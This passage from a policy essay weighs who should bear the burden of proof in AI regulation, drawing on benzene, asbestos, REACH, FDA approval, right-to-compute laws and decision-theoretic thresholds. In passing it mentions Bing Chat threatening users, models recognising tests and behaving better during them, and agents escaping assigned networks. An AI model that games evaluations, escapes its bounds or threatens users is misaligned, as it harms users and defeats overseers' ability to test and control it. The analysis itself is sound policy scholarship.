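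Stevens thought a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant. An industry witness had testified that the old benzene limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, which comes to 15 deaths over a 45-year career, or 1 in 2,000 workers. The industry's own upper estimate was within a factor of two of Stevens's example, so OSHA might have won if it had argued that the risk was significant.

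The case is a weaker precedent for AI than its reputation suggests. Only three of the nine justices joined the passage that put the burden on OSHA. Justice Lewis Powell agreed that the agency had to find a significant risk, but thought expert opinion could be enough when nobody could calculate the risk. Justice William Rehnquist wanted to strike down part of the statute, and four justices dissented. The case also interprets one law about one agency. Congress can put the burden elsewhere, and the ruling doesn't determine what a city council must prove before it passes an AI bill.

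In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court settled a question it had left open, holding that OSHA did not also have to weigh costs against benefits. But OSHA still had to show a significant risk. In 1985 it decided not to lower exposure limits for dust in cottonseed oil mills because it had too little evidence of such a risk, according to a later Justice Department account. All the medical experts thought the dust was more than a nuisance, and they recommended medical surveillance partly to collect the missing evidence.

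In 1987, nine years after its first attempt, OSHA reissued the benzene limit of 1 part per million, this time meeting the burden of proof with a numerical estimate of the risk. Whether that was a success depends on how many workers became ill during those nine years.

### The Toxic Substances Control Act

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 made a regulator carry the burden of proof on a much larger scale. In *Unreasonable Risk*, Rothschild (2023) explains that Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review new chemicals before they went on sale, but let tens of thousands of chemicals already in use stay on the market without safety testing. The EPA could restrict an existing chemical only by finding that it posed an "unreasonable risk".

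The law also made evidence hard to get. Before ordering a company to test a chemical, the EPA generally had to find that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it, which was difficult without data. Supporters of AI incident reporting have the same complaint, that regulators need evidence to justify the rules that would let them collect it.

The EPA chose asbestos as its test case. Scientists had agreed since the 1960s that asbestos causes cancer. The agency spent ten years and compiled a 45,000-page record before it issued *Asbestos* (1989), a rule banning the mineral in almost all products. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban.

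The EPA proved that asbestos was harmful but lost because the judges found it had not justified a total ban. They objected that the agency had left many of the ban's health benefits out of its calculations and then relied on them to justify the cost. The law also required the "least burdensome" adequate rule, and the EPA had compared a total ban only with doing nothing. It had not worked out how many lives milder restrictions would save, or at what cost. The agency did not try to ban another chemical already on the market before Congress changed the law in 2016.

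Rothschild argues that the agency could have justified the asbestos ban on costs and benefits with the information it already had. The agency's archives show that it refused to put figures on many of the benefits and fought with the White House budget office over which agency should deal with asbestos. Rothschild therefore disagrees with the many people who concluded that the law was hopeless because nothing could meet its requirements if asbestos could not.

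Rothschild may be right that the burden could be met, but an agency with ten years to prepare failed to meet it for one of the world's best-known carcinogens, and then stopped trying. Rothschild cites an estimate that workplace exposure to asbestos still kills more than 40,000 Americans a year. The ban could not have saved most of them, since asbestos diseases take decades to develop and many victims breathed the dust well before 1989. Still, the episode is strong evidence that putting the burden on regulators can leave safety gaps open even when proof of harm is plentiful, if the law also demands detailed proof that no milder rule would work.

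In the 2016 reform, Congress barred the EPA from considering costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, dropped the "least burdensome" test, and made it easier to order testing. In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that companies still imported. Rothschild had warned that the reform missed the underlying problem, because the agency would have to measure health harms well under any test.

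Manufacturers supported the reform because they wanted a single federal standard. By the 2010s, states had more than 1,100 laws on chemical harms. Democrats accepted tighter limits on state rules in exchange for a stronger EPA. The bipartisan AI proposal in Congress offers a similar trade. It would put duties on large developers and bar states for three years from regulating model development.

### Right-to-compute laws

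Montana law puts the burden on government to justify some restrictions on computing. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers state and local government actions that restrict owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes. Any such restriction that infringes fundamental rights to property and free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Governor Greg Gianforte signed the act on April 16, 2025, according to the Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025).

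Montana's act sets a much higher bar than the benzene case, in which OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. The act's wording resembles strict scrutiny, the toughest test that US courts apply to laws limiting constitutional rights. It defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that no less restrictive means can achieve. That last condition is close to the "least burdensome" test that helped defeat the asbestos ban.

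The act lists interests that qualify, including action against fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centers. Break-ins by AI agents are not on the list, but the list is open-ended. Whoever deploys an AI system that makes consequential decisions and controls critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, must write a risk management policy, but may do so after the system is running.

Supporters sometimes describe a stricter act than the one Montana passed. The Mackinac Center (2026), a free-market think tank in Michigan, writes that the act requires a mechanism for returning control to humans and limits compelling interests to public health or safety. The final text has neither provision, though an earlier draft from the Montana Legislature contained the health and safety wording.

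It is unclear how the act would apply to rules like those proposed in New York. It covers any "test" or "permit" that restricts the normal use of computing resources, so a state requirement for outside validation before deployment would probably have to meet the act's standard. A duty to report incidents might be exempt, because it restricts few people's use of a computer. The act is also an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can amend it, and it does not override federal law.

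ALEC's model bill, the *Right to Compute Act*, has the same test, and ALEC's political arm, ALEC Action, has promoted the idea in other states. ALEC Action told New Hampshire senators in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026) that the right to compute "flips that burden onto the government". Critics quoted by Gizmodo expect large corporations to benefit most, because state and local governments would find it harder to regulate AI projects.

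Montana's law was still the only one of its kind in April 2026. LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) counted five similar proposals in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, including a New Hampshire constitutional amendment that had already failed. The Ohio Legislature's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* was in a House committee in March. New Hampshire came closest to following Montana. Its House passed a bill in March, but the Senate referred it for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's record of *relative to the right to compute* (2026).

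## The case for making developers show that controls suffice

Right-to-compute laws make governments justify restrictions on AI. Under the opposite arrangement, a developer must show that its safeguards are good enough before it may release a system. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call this approval regulation and use the American agencies that regulate aircraft, medicines and nuclear power as models. An aircraft maker, for example, must get the Federal Aviation Administration to approve a design and then get separate approval to manufacture it.

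The EU's AI Act places a weaker form of this burden on developers. As *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains, developers of high-risk systems must complete specified safety processes before anyone uses those systems. But once official EU standards exist, the law will presume that developers who follow them comply with the Act. An official who thinks such a system is unsafe will then probably have to rebut that presumption, which moves part of the burden back to government.

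### Information and the cost of testing

A developer knows what data it used to train a model and what its engineers saw during testing, while a regulator often sees only the model's answers. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, note that trade-secret law often protects the rest of this information, and that a model may fail on one sample of test questions and pass on another. If the regulator has to prove that a model is unsafe, the developer benefits when the regulator lacks information.

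Testing is usually cheaper for the developer too. Suppose a thousand hospitals buy the same AI agent, and each must spend $50,000 to test it properly. Together they would spend $50 million, mostly repeating each other's work. The developer might do the common part once for $500,000, and could fix any faults before the first sale.

But the hospital knows things the developer doesn't, such as which of its systems the agent can reach and who is on duty at night to stop it. It may make sense to split the burden, so that the developer shows how the agent behaves under stated conditions and the hospital shows that it meets those conditions.

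A government could also leave the burden of proof where it is and give regulators the power to demand documents and run their own tests. This would help a lot, though regulators would have to know what to ask for.

### Who has a reason to look for danger

Casper and colleagues argue that companies choose which failures the public learns about. Their example is Bing Chat, an AI assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that sometimes threatened its users. Nobody was hurt, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it. Such a report would have helped other researchers but done little for Microsoft's image.

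One anecdote can't show how often this happens, and companies do sometimes volunteer embarrassing information, as Anthropic did about its model's visa applications. The legal incentives are stronger evidence. Casper and colleagues quote lawyers who warn companies about putting dangers in writing, because an engineer's email about a design fault can help the other side win a lawsuit. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 case in which a California court upheld punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto, partly because of Ford's internal documents. A company that looks hard for danger may therefore create evidence against itself that wouldn't exist if it had never looked.

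If a developer cannot sell a system without evidence of safety, it loses money by not testing. That is an improvement, but it gives the developer a reason to look for reassuring results, not necessarily for danger. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5 percent chance of passing a particular test by luck. A developer that runs 20 independent tests like this has a 64 percent chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.95²⁰), and could submit only the passing results. Drug companies had similar opportunities, and since 2007 US law has required them to register most clinical trials publicly, which makes failed trials harder to hide.

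Casper and colleagues want developers to document their risk assessments and safeguards, with full copies for the authorities and redacted ones for the public. Critics fear that the documents will lead to stricter rules and more lawsuits. Casper and colleagues accept that this can happen, but only if the evidence persuades people. They don't go as far as proposing approval regulation, and they concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. Their argument supports making developers produce evidence much more strongly than it supports keeping a product off the market whenever the evidence is inconclusive.

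### Irreversible harm and imposed risk

A company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot get the copies back, whereas a legislature can repeal a rule that proves unnecessary. When a decision can't be reversed, waiting is more valuable if people will learn something in the meantime. Suppose a one-year study would reveal whether a model is dangerous, and a year's delay would cost $1 billion in lost benefits. If there is a 5 percent chance that the model would cause $50 billion in damage, the expected damage from releasing it now is $2.5 billion, so it is better to wait. If the developer could withdraw the model after the first $5 billion in damage, the expected damage would be only $250 million, and it would be better to release it.

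Mark and Scher point out that governments have usually acted after a disaster. Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They argue that acting after a disaster may be too late for AI systems that surpass human intelligence.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before a useful system arrives. So this argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is strong for systems that could do permanent damage on a large scale, but is weak for an ordinary chatbot that its maker can switch off.

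Another argument is that a developer that profits from exposing patients to a risk they never accepted should, in fairness, have to justify that risk.

Almost everybody imposes some risk on others, and nobody could drive to work if they had to justify each trip in advance. In a 1972 theory of when people owe compensation, the legal scholar George Fletcher distinguished between mutual and one-sided risks. Drivers expose one another to roughly equal risks, but someone who stores explosives next to a house exposes the neighbors to a risk they do not impose in return. An AI agent with access to hospital systems looks more like the explosives. But patients may also benefit from the agent, so an official who blocks a good one imposes a risk on them.

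### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle combines these arguments, and it has weak and strong forms. The best-known weak form is in the Rio Declaration, adopted at a UN conference in 1992. It says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures, but it doesn't place the burden of proof on anyone.

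In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and activists set out a strong form of the precautionary principle in the Wingspread Statement. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option. Suppose a hospital wants to use AI to decide which patients a doctor should see first. The system might overlook someone with a heart attack, so the principle forbids using it. But without the system, overworked nurses might overlook more heart attacks, so the principle also forbids carrying on as before. Sunstein argues that people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and ignore others.

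A defender could say that the principle covers only new activities. That gives an answer, but only by assuming that deaths under the old arrangement count for less.

The philosopher Daniel Steel has a better reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that anyone who applies the principle must first state how serious a harm must be, and how strong the evidence for it, to justify a precaution. They must then apply the same test to the precaution itself. If a plausible route to several deaths is enough to restrict the hospital's AI, an equally plausible route from a ban to several deaths is enough to reject the ban. A rule that a nurse must check the AI's decisions might pass. If several precautions pass, Steel favors the least costly.

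This answers Sunstein's objection as long as the evidence threshold is reasonably high. If the principle covers anything that could conceivably lead to disaster, it covers nearly every precaution too and again forbids everything.

Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" to AI and concludes that governments may regulate existential risk without conclusive evidence. This conclusion also doesn't settle which side loses when the evidence is unclear.

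EU institutions combine precaution with proportionality, the requirement that a measure go no further than its aim justifies. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to both. In a 2000 statement on precaution, the European Commission treated reversing the burden of proof as suitable for particular products, such as medicines, but not as a general rule.

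### Drug approval since 1962

A 1938 US law required drug companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could start selling the drug by default.

In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence. While the company was still trying to satisfy her, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. In response, Congress passed a law in 1962 that also required companies to show in well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and barred them from selling it until the FDA approved it.

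The law also led the FDA to review drugs it had allowed between 1938 and 1962. By 1984, the agency had found 1,051 of 3,443 products (31 percent) ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of them for decades, but ordinary use had not exposed the problem because when a patient failed to recover, it was hard to tell whether the drug was ineffective or the illness was stubborn.

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known criticism of the 1962 law in 1973. American companies introduced more than 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and fewer than 20 a year afterwards. Peltzman found little sign that the share of ineffective drugs had fallen. However, the number of new drugs also fell in Britain in the 1960s, though less sharply, so the law was probably not the only cause of the American decline.

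Other critics tried to count the lives lost to delay. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could have saved about 10,000 American lives a year. But the delay also protected Americans from the drug's harms. Practolol caused severe eye damage in some patients, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

Better evidence comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the resulting faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had taken at most 56,000. Delay had clearly done harm, but Congress reduced it mainly by paying for more staff, and companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective.

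AI would be harder to approve than drugs in that developers release new models every few months and change them between releases, while a drug stays the same molecule for decades. Mark and Scher support approval regulation but worry that ordinary administrative procedure is too slow for it.

### REACH and "no data, no market"

The EU has tried placing the burden of proof for industrial chemicals on companies and on regulators. Before 2007, companies had to test any chemical that was not on the market in 1981 before selling more than 10 kilograms of it. Older chemicals made up over 99 percent of the volume sold. For these, the European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001) says that officials needed evidence of risk before they could demand the tests that might provide it, as under the US law on toxic substances. European authorities had selected for full assessment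 some 140 of the roughly 30,000 chemicals sold in quantities above one tonne.

The Commission also thought the burden on new chemicals had discouraged companies from developing safer replacements. An AI law that applied only to new models could likewise discourage developers from building safer ones, and keep customers on older systems with weaker safeguards.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, ended the different treatment in stages. Its Article 5, titled "No data, no market", bars companies from making or selling a chemical unless they have registered it where the law requires. The duty to register generally starts at one tonne a year. A registration must include study summaries and advice on safe use, with more data required at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes.

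Many of the files were poor. Germany's risk assessment institute, BfR (2018), reported on a review of more than 3,800 of them. *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Menz and colleagues, 2020) gave final figures for the middle tonnage range. The reviewers checked topics such as whether a chemical causes mutations or harms aquatic life. The table shows the average share of data entries that met the requirements.

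| Quantity per year | Compliant | Non-compliant | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes or more | 31% | 32% | 37% |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | 45% | 24% | 31% |

In the middle range, at least 46 percent of the files fell short on one or more topics. Only 12 percent of entries contained a standard test of the chemical itself. In over half of the entries, the company offered substitute data, often from a similar chemical, or a reason for not testing. The law allows this, and many of the justifications were acceptable. But Oertel and colleagues checked most of them only for formal requirements, not scientific quality, so a full review might well have found more failures.

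The European Chemicals Agency checked 286 registrations in 2018 and asked for more safety information in 211 of them, according to ECHA's *REACH data compliance needs to improve* (2019). It had mostly picked chemicals that already caused concern, so the rate for all registrations was probably lower. The agency's latest review of the law still lists data quality as a problem, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026). EU Transition Pathways' *Sectorial reports* notes, however, that the registrations have improved.

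Companies could sell chemicals with poor files because the agency checks a new registration mainly for completeness. It examines the quality of only some files, and does so while the chemical is already on sale. REACH required companies to produce evidence, but those with inconclusive evidence seldom had to stop selling. A burden of proof on AI developers could easily end up the same way if nobody with the time and skill reads what they submit.

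REACH was still a large improvement on what came before. Companies have registered more than 20,000 chemicals, and authorities can now at least see which data are missing.

### Does a demand for proof amount to a ban?

When people proposed in 2023 that developers of advanced AI bear the burden of proving safety, critics answered that nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe, so a law requiring such proof would ban AI development if enforced literally. Under looser enforcement, they expected the law to be worse than useless, because officials might accept an enormous file that only a large company could afford to write, or proof of something narrow and irrelevant, such as that a chatbot never uses racial slurs.

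Supporters reply that they are asking for evidence that meets a stated standard, not mathematical proof. The FDA approves chemotherapy drugs, which can kill patients, when the evidence shows that the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular group. An AI developer could likewise submit a safety case for a particular use. If the standard allowed a scheduling agent to leave its assigned network in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks, about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence that the agent met it. Running them would be expensive but feasible. A limit of one in a billion tasks would effectively ban the agent.

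This answer works well for risks that developers can test, but less well for a model that can recognize a test and behave better during it, because 3,000 clean trials might show only that the model recognized them. Developers could submit other evidence, such as how they trained the model, but researchers have not agreed on what would be enough to rule out deliberate deception. The critics are therefore close to right about systems that might escape human control, and a strict burden would keep such systems off the market for now. Some supporters would be content with that, because they think nobody should release a system that could cause a catastrophe until someone knows how to show that it won't.

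Critics also worry that strict rules in one country would hold back its careful developers and let reckless ones elsewhere get ahead. A national law can apply the same standard to everyone who sells in that country, including foreign companies, but it can't stop a foreign company from building the system abroad.

In the United States, the Constitution limits how far legislators can shift the burden. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a well-designed scheme for approving model releases. Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

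### When licenses can shift the burden

Singh and colleagues asked when a regulator who sees only test results could effectively place the burden of proof on developers. In their model, a company pays a fee to enter the market and gets a license whose value depends on how its AI system does in tests. The regulator wants a company to expect a profit if it meets the requirement and no profit if it doesn't. Companies know their own systems, so those that don't meet the requirement stay out of the market without anyone having to catch them. The burden is on the company because the tests start from the assumption that its system doesn't meet the requirement.

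They proved that such licenses exist if, and only if, every mixture of failing systems also fails. (There is a technical condition too, that a system exactly on the borderline counts as failing.)

Suppose a system must score above 70 percent on both medical and legal questions. System A scores 95 percent on medicine and 50 percent on law, and System B does the reverse, so both fail. A company could pick one of them at random for each question. This mixture would score 72.5 percent on both subjects and pass without the company improving either system.

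Suppose the fee is $10 million. The mixture meets the requirement, but its developer will enter only if a license for it is worth more than $10 million on average. That average is halfway between the averages for A and B, so a license must also be worth more than $10 million for at least one of them, which gives the developer of a failing system a reason to enter. If the regulator makes the license less generous until developers cannot profit from entering A or B, they cannot profit from entering the mixture either, so no license can attract the mixture while keeping out both A and B.

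The result is awkward for regulators, who like checklists. Requirements that would each work separately often don't work together. A cautious regulator can treat every mixture of failing systems as a failure, but this excludes good systems. In the example, it would exclude an honest system that scored 84 percent on both subjects, because a mixture of two failing systems (one scoring 100 and 69 percent, the other 69 and 100) would score slightly higher. Alternatively, the regulator can require only a good average across subjects. This is enforceable, but System A would pass while getting half the legal questions wrong.

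Singh and colleagues also tried their licenses on image classifiers that distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. In the training pictures, 95 percent of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a system could take the shortcut of judging by the background. They set the fee at 15 units and capped the value of a license at 250. A system trained to avoid the shortcut reached the cap as test results accumulated, while one that relied on it never earned back its fee. The ratio of fee to cap works as a standard of proof, since a failing system can reach the cap by luck at most 6 percent of the time (15 ÷ 250).

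The proof covers requirements that a regulator can state in terms of test results. It doesn't show which test scores would keep a hospital safe, and it assumes that a system behaves in use as it does in tests. It also assumes that companies stay out of a market when they expect to lose money, but a developer racing to be first might pay the fee and take the risk.

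## How much proof to require

Under the licenses that Singh and colleagues designed, a failing system can reach the maximum payout by luck up to 6 percent of the time. Whether that is low enough depends on what happens when a bad system gets through.

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) makes the same point about science in general. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist must decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer needs very good evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but much less evidence that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

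### A threshold from the cost of mistakes

A legislature can express Rudner's idea as a number. Let *p* again be the probability that a safety gap exists, *U* the loss from an unneeded rule, and *M* the loss from a missed gap.

- If the legislature adds the rule, it loses *U* when there was no gap, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *U*.
- If it adds no rule, it loses *M* when there was a gap, so its expected loss is *p* × *M*.

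Adding the rule is better when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *U*, or equivalently, when *p* is larger than *U* / (*U* + *M*).

If an unneeded rule causes 1 unit of harm and a missed gap causes 9, the threshold for adding a rule is a 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent, chance that the gap is real. A council that adds ten rules at exactly this threshold can expect nine to be unneeded. Those nine cause 9 units of harm in total, as much as the one gap it would otherwise have missed. If the two harms were reversed, the threshold would be 90 percent.

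The threshold also determines who bears the burden of proof. Developers bear it at a threshold of 10 percent and regulators bear it at 90 percent, with a 90 percent standard of proof in both cases.

The legal scholar John Kaplan applied this reasoning to juries in the 1960s, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* explains. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

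*M* has to be a net loss, because a rule costs money even when it works. If a gap does 10 units of harm and the rule costs 1, missing the gap means a net loss of 9. If the rule would prevent only half the harm, the net loss is 4, and the threshold rises from 10 to 20 percent. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, shows that the threshold for juries also depends on how much people value correct verdicts. The same ten-to-one ratio between the two errors can give a threshold anywhere from 55 to 95 percent.

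People also disagree widely about the losses. Jellema describes a survey about restraining patients in psychiatric hospitals. The typical former patient thought one unnecessary restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it, while the typical doctor thought one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary restraints. By Kaplan's formula, the former patients would require a 99 percent chance that a restraint was needed before anyone used it, and the doctors about 13 percent. AI developers and hospital patients might well disagree as much about a rule on agents.

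Jellema suggests estimating the losses, seeing what threshold follows, and reconsidering the estimates if the threshold seems unreasonable. Jellema's first figures for locking up repeat violent offenders gave a threshold of about 10 percent, which seemed far too low, and revised figures gave about 50 percent. A council could abuse this method by adjusting the losses until they supported what it already wanted, but its critics would at least know which figure to dispute.

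### Cheaper rules and weaker evidence

Unlike a jury, which must choose between guilty and not guilty, a legislature can choose a milder rule. Analysts can compare rules with a break-even calculation, which Circular A-4 suggests for unmeasured benefits and Sunstein (2014) recommends in *The Limits of Quantification*. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) adapts an example of Sunstein's, in which a project has $60 million in benefits and $55 million in costs but kills 1,000 sea otters. The project is worth stopping if a sea otter is worth more than $5,000, and people can debate that without agreeing on an exact price.

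For AI, the unknown is often the chance of harm. Suppose a rule costs $50 million a year and halves the yearly chance that AI agents cause a $10 billion disaster. If that chance is 1 percent, the rule prevents $50 million of damage a year on average (0.5 × 0.01 × $10 billion), so it pays for itself if the chance is at least 1 percent. The threshold formula gives the same result, with *U* at $50 million and *M* at $4.95 billion, which is the $5 billion of damage prevented minus the cost of the rule.

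A reporting duty might cost $5 million a year and cut the chance of the disaster by a tenth, because other companies would hear about break-ins sooner. The duty pays for itself if the chance of the disaster is at least 0.5 percent. The table shows each option's average net benefit per year.

| Yearly chance of the disaster | $50 million rule | $5 million reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | −$30 million | −$1 million |
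| 0.8% | −$10 million | +$3 million |
| 2% | +$50 million | +$15 million |

The reporting duty needs less proof than the stronger rule, but not in proportion to its cost. It costs a tenth as much but prevents only a fifth as much damage, so the chance of disaster needed to justify it is half as high. If the duty cut that chance by only 1 percent of its initial level, the initial chance would have to be 5 percent for the duty to pay for itself, five times what the expensive rule requires. Supporters of a cheap rule therefore still have to show that it works.

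If the chance of disaster is above about 1.1 percent, the stronger rule has a larger net benefit than the reporting duty. The table does not account for how the reports would help the council estimate that chance.

The method is less useful when nobody has any idea whether the chance is above or below the break-even point. Sunstein (2013), in *Nonquantifiable*, finds it most useful when an agency can identify a lower or upper bound. *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis* reports that, without a bound, Sunstein suggests comparing the result with familiar benefit values, such as the roughly $9 million that US agencies then put on preventing one death. At that value, a rule costing $50 million a year would have to save about six lives a year.

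### What a statistical test presumes

When the evidence comes from statistical tests of an AI system, the burden of proof can depend on the choice of null hypothesis, the claim that the tester keeps unless the results would be very surprising if it were true. Legislators may not notice this choice. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that an auditor can presume either that an AI system complies with the law or that it doesn't. Whoever wants to overturn the presumption has to supply the evidence.

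A law might allow an agent to leave its assigned network in at most 1 percent of tasks. If an auditor presumes compliance and the agent never leaves in 100 trials, it passes, because the trials give no reason to reject that presumption. The same result is not enough if the auditor presumes non-compliance, because an agent just over the limit would get through 100 trials without a failure about 37 percent of the time, far above the usual cutoff of 5 percent. To pass, the agent would need about 300 trials without a failure.

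Presuming compliance can be very lenient when the test has few trials. In 100 trials, the auditor would need at least four escapes to reject compliance at the 5 percent level. An agent that escaped three times as often as the law allows would still pass about 65 percent of the time.

The presumption also affects how much data companies hand over. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Cen and Alur note that the law calls for "statistically significant" audits but doesn't specify the null hypothesis. If auditors presume that a tool is fair, an employer does best by releasing as little data as possible, since a small sample can rarely prove bias. The employer has a reason to release more if auditors presume bias instead.

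The law's wording also has a logical problem. A significance test can reject the null hypothesis but cannot confirm it. An auditor who took fairness as the null hypothesis could therefore never produce a significant finding that a tool was fair, however much data the employer supplied.

The 5 percent cutoff is a choice about which mistakes to risk. Douglas (2000) explains this in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* with animal tests of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. A stricter cutoff produces fewer false alarms, which lead to overregulation, but it misses more real effects, which leads to underregulation. Only a better test, such as one with more animals, reduces both errors. A two-year cancer study on 200 rats cost about $3 million, and with 50 rats at each dose it could not detect an extra cancer in one rat out of 100.

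### Who should weigh the mistakes

One reply to Rudner is that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decision to somebody else. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued that a scientist cannot sensibly accept or reject the claim that a vaccine is free of live virus, because the harm from a mistake depends on how people use the vaccine. The same probability might be high enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not children. For AI rules, this would mean that technical staff estimate *p* and elected officials choose *U* and *M*.

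It is sensible for engineers to estimate the probability of harm and for others to decide how much risk the public should bear. This stops engineers from quietly making that decision themselves. Rudner anticipated this proposal and objected that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. His objection isn't very serious in practice, since the scientist can report a range.

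Douglas has a better objection. Scientists make many judgment calls before they have any probability to report, and officials never hear about most of them. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of liver tumors in rats given dioxin. Other pathologists examined the same slides in 1980 for the EPA and in 1990 for the paper industry, and the three tumor counts differed. The seven experts in 1990 disagreed so much that they settled cases by majority vote. Counting every doubtful growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer, and Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after the 1990 count.

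Engineers who review the records of AI agents face similar doubtful cases. An agent that tries a password it found in a file may be attacking the system or just following a badly written instruction. If the engineers count all such cases as confusion, the estimate of *p* that reaches the council will be too low, and the council will have no way of knowing. Jeffrey's division of work can still work if the engineers also report how many cases were doubtful and what the estimate would be if those cases were counted as attacks.

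### What waiting can buy

A council that isn't sure about a rule can put off the decision. This makes sense if it is likely to learn something that could change its mind, and if the benefit of learning it outweighs the harm of the delay.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows how close this calculation can be. In his example, a policy to stop a pollutant has an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion and prevents an expected $2.5 billion of damage. By ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government should adopt it at once. But in ten years the government will know whether each ton of the pollutant does $10 or $30 of damage a year, and if the figure is $10, it will regret having adopted the policy. Waiting for that information is therefore worth $87 million more than adopting the policy now.

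Pindyck then assumes that the pollution breaks down by 1 percent a year instead of 2. This makes more of the damage permanent, and adopting the policy at once is now better than waiting by $162 million. Irreversible damage is therefore a reason to act early, even though unrecoverable costs are a reason to wait.

A legislature can end most of the cost of a reporting duty by repealing it, so there is little to gain by waiting for more proof. Waiting makes more sense for a licensing scheme that makes companies rebuild their products, or for a statute that Congress might leave unchanged for 40 years, as it did with the Toxic Substances Control Act. Waiting is riskier when a developer is about to publish a model for anyone to download, because a rule adopted after publication may be useless.

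Delaying the technology itself is a separate decision, and it provides information only if people can learn about the harm without using the technology. Gans (2024) makes this point in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, in reply to proposals for a pause. Suppose an AI system produces $1 billion in benefits a year and, if it is harmful, causes $4 billion in damage a year. If there is nothing to learn, releasing it is worthwhile only when the chance that it is harmful is below 25 percent.

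Now suppose a year of use would reveal the harm, and the developer could then withdraw the system. At a 35 percent chance of harm, the first year loses $400 million on average. But there is a 65 percent chance that the system is harmless and brings in $1 billion in the second year, an average gain of $650 million. Releasing the system is therefore better than delaying it for a year, which would not reveal whether it is harmful. If the developer could not withdraw it, the average loss over two years would be $800 million, and full release would be a mistake. Gans finds that a limited release can still be worthwhile in such cases when the odds are close.

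Other economists assume that people learn as time passes, for example through laboratory research. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) and conclude that society should adopt a risky technology gradually. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

AI agents probably involve both kinds of learning. Researchers can build a copy of a hospital's network and see whether an agent breaks out of it, but an agent that recognizes the test may behave differently in a real hospital. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator who can learn in both ways and a company that may know more than the regulator and worry less about harm to others. It proves that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the company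 may expand in each period and adjusting this "adaptive speed limit" as evidence arrives. For example, the regulator might allow an agent in 10 hospitals in the first year and in 100 in the second if nothing has gone wrong.

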